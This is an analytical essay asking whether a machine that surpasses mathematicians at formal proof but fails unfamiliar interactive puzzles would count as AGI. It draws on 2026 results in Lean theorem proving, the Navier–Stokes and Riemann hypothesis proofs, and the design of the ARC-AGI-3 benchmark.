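# Theorem Proving, Interactive Puzzles and the Definition of AGI

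## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine whose intelligence is general, like a person's, rather than narrow, like a chess program's. People disagree about what "general" requires, and in July 2026 a single system made the disagreement concrete. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported. Mathematicians had failed for about half a century to prove the conjecture, which is a claim about networks of dots and lines. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games played on a coloured grid with no instructions or stated goal. People without training work out most of the games in a few minutes. OpenAI staff presented the two results together in *How enabling two settings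 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and wrote that the low score had puzzled them.

Suppose a future machine proved theorems that no mathematician could, but couldn't figure out how a simple game works by trying things. Would it be AGI? The answer affects how to define the term, because people often define AGI by performance on a set of tests, and this machine would do brilliantly on some and fail others.

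### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can write a proof when given a theorem, or name a move when given a written description of a game's screen. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before answering, which lets it use more computation on harder problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that language models without this step can only recall and blend patterns from their training data, while reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model.

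A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A test suite is a group of benchmarks with a rule for turning their scores into one verdict.

The harness is the software around a model. In a game, it shows the model the current grid, passes on any record it has kept of earlier moves, reads the model's reply, carries out the move, and repeats. NVIDIA (2026) describes the harness as the part of an agent that determines how the model receives context, uses tools and maintains state. The harness can determine the result. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it. With a minimal harness, which carried forward only the notes the model wrote, Astra reached 62.7%. With a harness that also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories,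 it reached 99.9%. A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and "system" below means the pair.

The exact definition of AGI is disputed, as Fortune (2026) remarked in its report on Astra, and there is no agreement even on what sort of thing to measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that makes ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The technology writer Alberto Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), complains that AI companies prefer definitions based on economic output, such as a share of an office worker's tasks or a level of revenue. A machine could meet an economic definition and still be far worse than humans at acquiring new skills.

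### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether an AI system can be great at mathematics and hopeless at simple games may be asking whether this is logically possible, whether it has happened, or how a word should be used.

Logical possibility is the easiest of these to settle. A program could run through every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof from a fixed set of axioms. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that follows from those axioms, including those no mathematician will ever reach, but it would have no means of playing a game. This description contains no contradiction, so it is logically possible to prove theorems without being able to play games. No real computer could run such a program to completion, though, and we can learn very little from the example about the machines people build.

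The evidence on whether any real system has shown the combination changed between July and December. GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a case in July, though OpenAI disputed what the low score meant. By September the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, did well at both. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models above 97% on that benchmark by November. Under the minimal harness, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra under that harness in December.

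Whether to call such a system AGI depends on what the term means and whether that meaning is a good one to have, which none of these scores can show. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, objects that a well-known article on the subject slips from talking about general intelligence to talking about "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone might grant that a machine has general intelligence of some sort and still not call it AGI, perhaps because they reserve that label for machines that match people at everything.

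Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments. Astra's success does not show that every superb theorem prover will also be good at games, since one system with both abilities is no evidence that the two must occur together. Concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked general intelligence because it failed at the games would require a further premise connecting the two.

### The argument in numbered premises

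The case against treating mathematical brilliance as AGI, and against defining AGI by a list of tests, runs as follows.

1. A system working only in text could surpass mathematicians at proof and fail unfamiliar interactive puzzles that ordinary people solve.
2. A system that fails such puzzles lacks general intelligence.

*So superhuman proof is not sufficient for AGI.*

3. If AGI means passing a test suite, the verdict on a system depends on which tests the suite contains and on the rule for combining their scores.

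*So the definition needs a defence that the suite cannot supply.*

The step to the first conclusion is valid. Let P stand for surpassing mathematicians at proof, F for failing the puzzles, and G for having general intelligence. Premise 1 is that some possible system has both P and F. Premise 2 is that no possible system has both F and G. Together they imply that some possible system has P without G, so P does not suffice for G. AGI requires G by definition, so P does not suffice for AGI either.

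How much premise 1 has to establish depends on the opponent's view. One view is that superhuman theorem proving is general intelligence by definition. A single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute this, and the program that checks every string is one. A much more interesting view is that any superhuman prover we are likely to build will be general, because the easiest way to get that good at mathematics is to get good at thinking. The string-checking program does not refute this second view, so the "could" in premise 1 has to mean something like "could realistically, with methods of the kind now in use", and the measurements of 2026 then matter a great deal.

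Premise 2 is a strong claim too. Many people sometimes do badly at an unfamiliar game, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The premise is plausible only if "fails" means failing nearly all of a wide range of puzzles that ordinary people solve. It also applies only to systems that fail. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean that AGI had arrived, but that as long as the benchmark is unsolved, one can be very confident that it has not. Astra's 99.9% therefore does not refute premise 2, which implies nothing about whether a system that passes is AGI.

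For premise 3, suppose a suite has two benchmarks, one of proof and one of unfamiliar games, and a system scores 98% on proof and 8% on games. The system passes if the rule requires an average of 50%, because its average is 53%. It fails if the rule requires 50% on each benchmark, and it passes if the designers leave the games out. None of its scores is a reason to prefer one rule to another. Choosing a rule requires an account of what general intelligence is, and that account has to come from outside the suite.

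### Who argues this way

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, explained the reasoning in simple terms in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, while ARC-AGI-3 was still in development. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn new things. Programs already win at chess and Go, he said, but they "cannot generalize to new domains". A Go program, for example, cannot learn English. He made the same criticism of language models that pass any graduate-level exam. He said they have "spiky intelligence", which is very high in some areas but lacks a human's ability to generalise.

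The chess comparison is helpful, but it doesn't fully support Kamradt's argument. A chess program is narrow by construction, since it accepts only chess positions. A language model that proves theorems can also write software, hold a conversation and at least attempt a game it has never seen. The comparison does show that top performance in one domain is not, on its own, evidence of an ability to learn another. It leaves open whether proof is a domain in the way that chess is, or whether it draws on abilities that would also help with a new game.

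The Foundation has a further reason for distrusting skill. On its page about its benchmarks, ARC Prize argues that unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill for a system and so hide how poorly it generalises. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that reasoning models succeed in domains that their training data cover well and where correctness can be checked exactly. Mathematics has a huge literature and checkable proofs, while a newly invented game has no literature. If the paper is right, we should expect such models to do better at proofs than at new games, which gives premise 1 some support beyond bare possibility.

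The Foundation also used premise 2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, presented its data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. Romero goes further and holds that AGI will not exist until systems have mastered every version of the ARC-AGI tests, and may not exist even then.

### Who resists, and at which premise

OpenAI's objection applies to premise 1, or at least to the best evidence for it. Its staff attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, made a partial concession. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose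 settings that every customer can use.

To test premise 1, the next two sections define superhuman proof and the learning of unfamiliar games, and the one after them looks for reasons to expect a machine to have one ability without the other. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol then shows how large the gap between them was in practice. A more general objection to the premise is that one underlying ability may produce both skills. A machine with enough of that ability to outdo mathematicians would then be unlikely to have too little for a simple game. A separate section examines the evidence.

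Some philosophers and computer scientists reject Premise 2. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. They weigh tiers of evidence rather than look for a single decisive test. In a summary of the comment, Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, lists ordinary conversation as the lowest tier, olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving as the next, and revolutionary discoveries as the highest. Chen, Belkin and colleagues find that the leading models already meet the lower two.

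The comment appeared in February 2026, a month before ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for the leading AI systems on the new games. If Chen and colleagues were right that the systems of that winter were generally intelligent, premise 2 is false, because those systems failed the puzzles almost completely. Kamradt would presumably answer that holding a conversation and winning olympiad medals are just more skills, and that no number of skills amounts to the ability to acquire new ones. The two sides disagree about whether general intelligence means having many abilities or being able to gain them. The section on rival definitions considers premise 2 in light of that dispute.

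One way to avoid premise 3 is to deny that AGI means passing tests. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The writer M.G. Siegler reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Premise 3 doesn't apply to a spiritual concept, but such a concept can't help anyone find out whether a given machine is AGI.

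Those who do want to find out still have to rely on tests that somebody has chosen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically useful work was missing from the launch. ARC Prize saw the same 99.9% score but declined to call Astra AGI, reasoning that ARC's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The section on defining AGI by a test suite discusses what could justify one selection of tests, and one way of combining them, over another.

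## What superhuman formal reasoning consists of

Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions from stated premises by steps that a reader or a program can check. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A proof starts from established theorems and from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and every later line has to follow from earlier ones. Premise 1 supposes a system that surpasses mathematicians at this. Some systems did so in 2026, but "surpasses" can mean several things, and people contributed far more to some of the famous results than to others.

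### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols. To show that the square of an even number is even, one might write: "If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, so n × n = 2(k × n), which is even." The reader fills in small steps, such as moving the brackets. Research papers leave much larger gaps. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

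A proof assistant is a program that checks every step and tolerates no gaps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reserves the term "formal proof" for a proof that has passed an exhaustive check of this kind, right down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language, as Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains. In Lean, the main step of the proof above looks like this:

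```
theorem even_square (n k : Nat) (h : n = 2 * k) : n * n = 2 * (k * n) := by
  rw [h, Nat.mul_assoc]
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, n and k, gives the name h to the assumption that n equals 2k, and ends with the conclusion. The second line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", first uses h to replace n with 2k throughout. It then applies `Nat.mul_assoc`, a theorem included with Lean, to change (a × b) × c to a × (b × c). The two sides of the equation are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. Without `Nat.mul_assoc`, Lean would have rejected it.

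A new proof in Lean can cite any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, instead of building everything from the axioms. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof that established much less than its author announced.

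Buzzard therefore wants people to ask four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI system. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that it runs through Lean without errors? Is the theorem it proves the one that was announced? Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs? In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but the example shows that a paper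 can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main theorem.

### How the systems find proofs

A verifier is any procedure that reliably separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and Lean is an extremely good verifier for proofs. In the simplest setup, a language model proposes a proof, or the next step of one, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error that the model uses to try again. The model can make any number of mistakes without producing a false proof, because Lean rejects them. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system of this kind, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, that solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

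Developers can use the same check to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For proofs, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. In one common scheme, the model makes several attempts at the same theorem, and training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average. If two of ten attempts succeed, the average is 0.2, so each success has a weight of +0.8 and each failure −0.2. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean, and nobody had to mark the answers. Together with a separate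 geometry system, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

It isn't clear how closely the newest systems follow this recipe. OpenAI's account of the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof gives 28 August 2026 as the date training began, but doesn't describe the method. Many systems also work in prose and turn to Lean only at the end. Other language models often check the prose, criticizing a draft and sending it back. Joseph Howlett's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (Scientific American, 2026) describes such arrangements and reports that they help to weed out nonsense. They are less reliable than Lean because a model can miss an error.

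A verifier also makes it worthwhile to attempt a proof many times. Suppose each attempt at a theorem independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing a proof, and ten thousand are nearly sure to produce one. Without a verifier, somebody would have to find the correct proof among thousands of bad ones.

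In practice the attempts aren't independent, because agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) divide up the work and share what they find. For the Fermat project, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built a platform called Prove2Me, which arranges a large theorem as a tree of smaller statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Agents can prove different statements at the same time, and the platform tracks which theorems depend on which. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI put its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and passed the best ideas from one group to the next.

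### Faster, broader, or beyond what anyone has proved

The first result to attract wide attention was not superhuman. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but some of the students scored higher. Howlett also points out that olympiad problems are more like homework than research.

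Early in 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI models a test closer to research, called the First Proof challenge. It consisted of ten lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one) from their own unpublished papers, so no model could have seen the answers. Publicly available chatbots proved two. Google's in-house effort proved six and OpenAI's proved five, with an unknown amount of human help. The autumn's results were much better.

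The later results could be superhuman in different senses. A system might prove theorems faster than people, work across more fields than any one person could master, or prove theorems that no human has proved. Each is a separate achievement with its own evidence.

The best evidence for speed comes from formalization, turning a known proof into one that a proof assistant can check. People used to do this by hand. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves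 no step unproved.

Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant for a project that included formalizing much of the same theorem, so he was well placed to judge. He compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and the code faithfully follows the early literature. But he was impressed that a machine could work through thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in 11 days.

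The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case on a larger scale. It lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work went slightly beyond transcription, since *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and uses a different proof. One reservation is that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that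 the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

A system can show breadth by getting results on many problems at once. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equalled it on 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work. But no single expert covers all those areas, and few would spend months on each problem.

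FrontierMath gives similar evidence. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd looked back at old forecasts and reported that models had reached 94% on it by September. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year. The benchmark's problems cover much of modern mathematics, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check, such as a number. A high score therefore shows that a system can find answers across many fields, but not that its reasoning would pass as a proof.

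OpenAI's October release is stronger evidence of breadth, because it consisted of research papers. OpenAI retracted three of them, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. After the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", in prose as well as in Lean. They specialize in formal proof, and their enthusiasm was not uncritical, since the same post warns against rushing to formalize everything.

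### Theorems that no human had proved

GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July is an example of superhuman formal reasoning, and two much more famous problems followed. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under these equations, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

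On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that a fluid's speed can become infinite, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth outside force acts on it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is making the large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. About 10,000 agents, running on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof in 88 hours. Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

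Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result on 20 November. They had used AI heavily. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the result on his blog as a breakdown without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that it would have been huge news if Alpöge hadn't announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

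The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove this, but Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the share of these points known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The November proof covers all of them. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

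Mathematicians took about a day to satisfy themselves that the proof was correct, and few prose proofs have ever been tested so severely. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

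Famous problems can mislead as evidence, since a company might try hundreds and announce only the few that happen to suit a machine. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this suspicion was reasonable earlier but no longer holds. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test to watch.

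These results show that AI systems, sometimes with human help, can prove theorems that no human has proved. The machine imagined in premise 1 proves theorems that no mathematician could prove, which is harder to establish. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, had a 940-page draft of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI models found problems in it within hours of its release, and he considers it far from ready. But nobody can show that he or someone else would not have succeeded given another fifty years. The premise doesn't need that stronger claim, because a system that settles in days or months what the best mathematicians could not settle in a century surpasses them at proof in any ordinary sense.

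### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff made a real contribution to the Navier–Stokes result by deciding how to deploy ten thousand agents, though they didn't find the proof themselves. They chose the problem, which the Clay Institute had already stated precisely, and asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others.

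OpenAI also had a hint, because it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Anyone who believes that a problem has just been solved has much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it. The rumours related to Buckmaster and Alpöge, and this led to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and acknowledges their priority on a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If so, some of the ideas behind the machine's proof may have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

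The human share of the work on the Riemann hypothesis was larger, and nobody disputes this. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account of how he steered the work, starting in an easier mathematical setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes, who wrote in Quanta Magazine that Alpöge spent months in repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the 377 results Kakaes counts in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

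Premise 1 concerns a machine, so the October results are better evidence for it than the Riemann proof, the most famous result. Most of the October results involved very little human steering, while the Riemann proof came from a machine and an outstanding number theorist working together. The Navier–Stokes proof lies somewhere between. All of these results drew on earlier human mathematics, as any mathematician's work does. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the Riemann argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

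### Cleverness and intelligence

In a post of December 2025, before any of the results of 2026, Tao drew a distinction that bears on whether proving such theorems takes general intelligence. He doubted that genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of the AI tools of the time, but he thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant an ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These might include chance, brute force, or tricks traceable to the training data, with strict verification to filter out the failures. He suggested that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together to some degree in humans but are much more separate in AI tools.

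His description fits the propose-and-check loop very well, and it also fits the early First Proof answers. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind that challenge, compared the answers' style to 19th-century mathematics. Howlett explained that by this he meant that modern mathematicians often prove something by inventing a new concept that makes the truth easier to see, while the models tended to assemble existing tools in roundabout ways. There were exceptions even then, including one proof that several mathematicians found beautiful and would never have thought of.

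The opposite view is that research mathematics already requires general ability. Someone working on an open problem has no textbook procedure to follow. They have to decide which smaller results are worth proving, notice when an approach is going nowhere, and see that an idea from one field might work in another. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reason similarly when they count doctoral-level problem solving and revolutionary discoveries as evidence of general intelligence. We would call a person who could do all this generally intelligent, and it seems unfair to withhold the term from a machine merely because many of its attempts fail, since many of a mathematician's attempts fail too.

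The results of 2026 make it hard to dismiss "cleverness" as luck or copying. Ten thousand lucky guesses would not produce a vortex whose enormous forces cancel exactly, and an argument that draws on half a century of number theory is not a trick copied from somewhere. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann result, they wrote of "the new ideas in this proof", although it may take years before people understand those ideas well enough to say how new they are.

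But Tao's distinction concerns how a system reaches its answers and how well those methods would work elsewhere, and a list of theorems is limited evidence about that. Each of the great results began with a precise statement that people had written down, and a verifier could check whether the system had succeeded. Howlett notes that research mathematics also involves posing interesting questions, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking. So far the systems have shown much less of that ability. The view that research mathematics requires general ability is most convincing when "research mathematics" includes choosing the questions, which people have mostly done themselves.

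## What interactive generalisation is and how ARC-AGI-3 scores it

A theorem prover starts from a precise statement, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects on the grid behave and what counts as winning.

Interactive generalisation is the ability to learn the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, and then to succeed there. An environment is a world that changes in response to a player's actions, here usually a small game. Premise 1 is about a hypothetical machine without this ability, and premise 2 is a conclusion drawn from that lack, so the evidence for both depends on how well ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability.

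### Four abilities

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper divides the ability into four parts. Exploration is getting information by acting, since a new environment shows very little at the start. Modelling is turning observations into an account of how the environment works that is good enough to predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is deciding which future states are worth reaching when nobody has named one. Planning and execution is finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

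Modelling is the easiest of these to define exactly. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. They treat a player's understanding as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect. In the game BP35, for example, a green support disappears if the player clicks it, and the player's character rises if gravity points up and the cell above is clear. The player chooses each action using this list, W, and everything seen so far. W may be incomplete or wrong, and the player may add a mechanism or correct one after seeing the result.

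A single action often serves several of the four parts. Liu and colleagues found that 47% of people's actions pursued a goal, 9% gathered information, and 28% did both. One player joined two shapes to "try and see what happens", which was both an attempt to win and an experiment. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action the same, so it doesn't have to separate the two purposes.

### Learning a new game and mastering an old one

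Like Kamradt, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks that a machine's success at particular games is weak evidence of whether it can play one it has never seen. He and his colleagues argued this in a 2026 paper.

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. A reinforcement learning system may play one game millions or billions of times, and it tends to learn the details of that game instead of anything more general. Changing the colours or shifting objects on the screen can ruin its play. Chess and Go programs that plan ahead are more flexible, but they need a fast, accurate simulator to try out moves, so somebody has to supply the rules first. Language models have trained mainly on text, and much less on sequences of game states and actions.

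People also need far less practice. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* cites research in which a system trained by reinforcement learning might need four million interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. A typical person works out even entirely new mechanics in under 10 hours. Togelius and his colleagues therefore propose testing whether a system can play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, a shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The system would have no earlier training on these games and no more playing time than a person would need.

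Some researchers thought that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unfamiliar game. After adapting an older game benchmark for such models, Togelius said in an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They absolutely suck. All of them." That is no longer true of small puzzle games, given GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September. The score doesn't show how Astra would do on Togelius's own test, because most ARC-AGI-3 games take a few minutes and wait for the player to move, while a commercial game can last tens of hours and demand quick reactions.

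Togelius and his colleagues also suggest that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, a definite goal and immediate feedback, and that AI systems have mastered it by training on it extensively. Proving theorems in Lean fits that description just as well.

### From static grids to games

ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark in a series. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. A single rule, such as filling in each enclosed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps, and people take about five minutes per task.

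*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one.

Both benchmarks are static, meaning the test-taker receives all the evidence at once and submits an answer. They test modelling and some planning, but don't require the test-taker to explore or to discover a goal.

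They were also vulnerable to training. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this for millions of tasks. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's standard colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC tasks, but weaker evidence that it included mass-produced imitations, since anyone can download the public tasks.

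In response, the Foundation made only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games public, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one.

### How the games work

Every game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After each action, the player receives a new grid, or a short series of them if something moves across the screen. The controls are a subset of five keys, an undo button and cell selection. Nothing changes between turns and only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length before each move without penalty.

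The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covers how to reply and what the model can carry forward to its next turn, but not what winning consists of.

The games are designed to require only what psychologists call core knowledge. Players need to understand that objects persist and can collide or hide one another. They also need basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, some intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act on purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and they aren't supposed to rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game's only public name is a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

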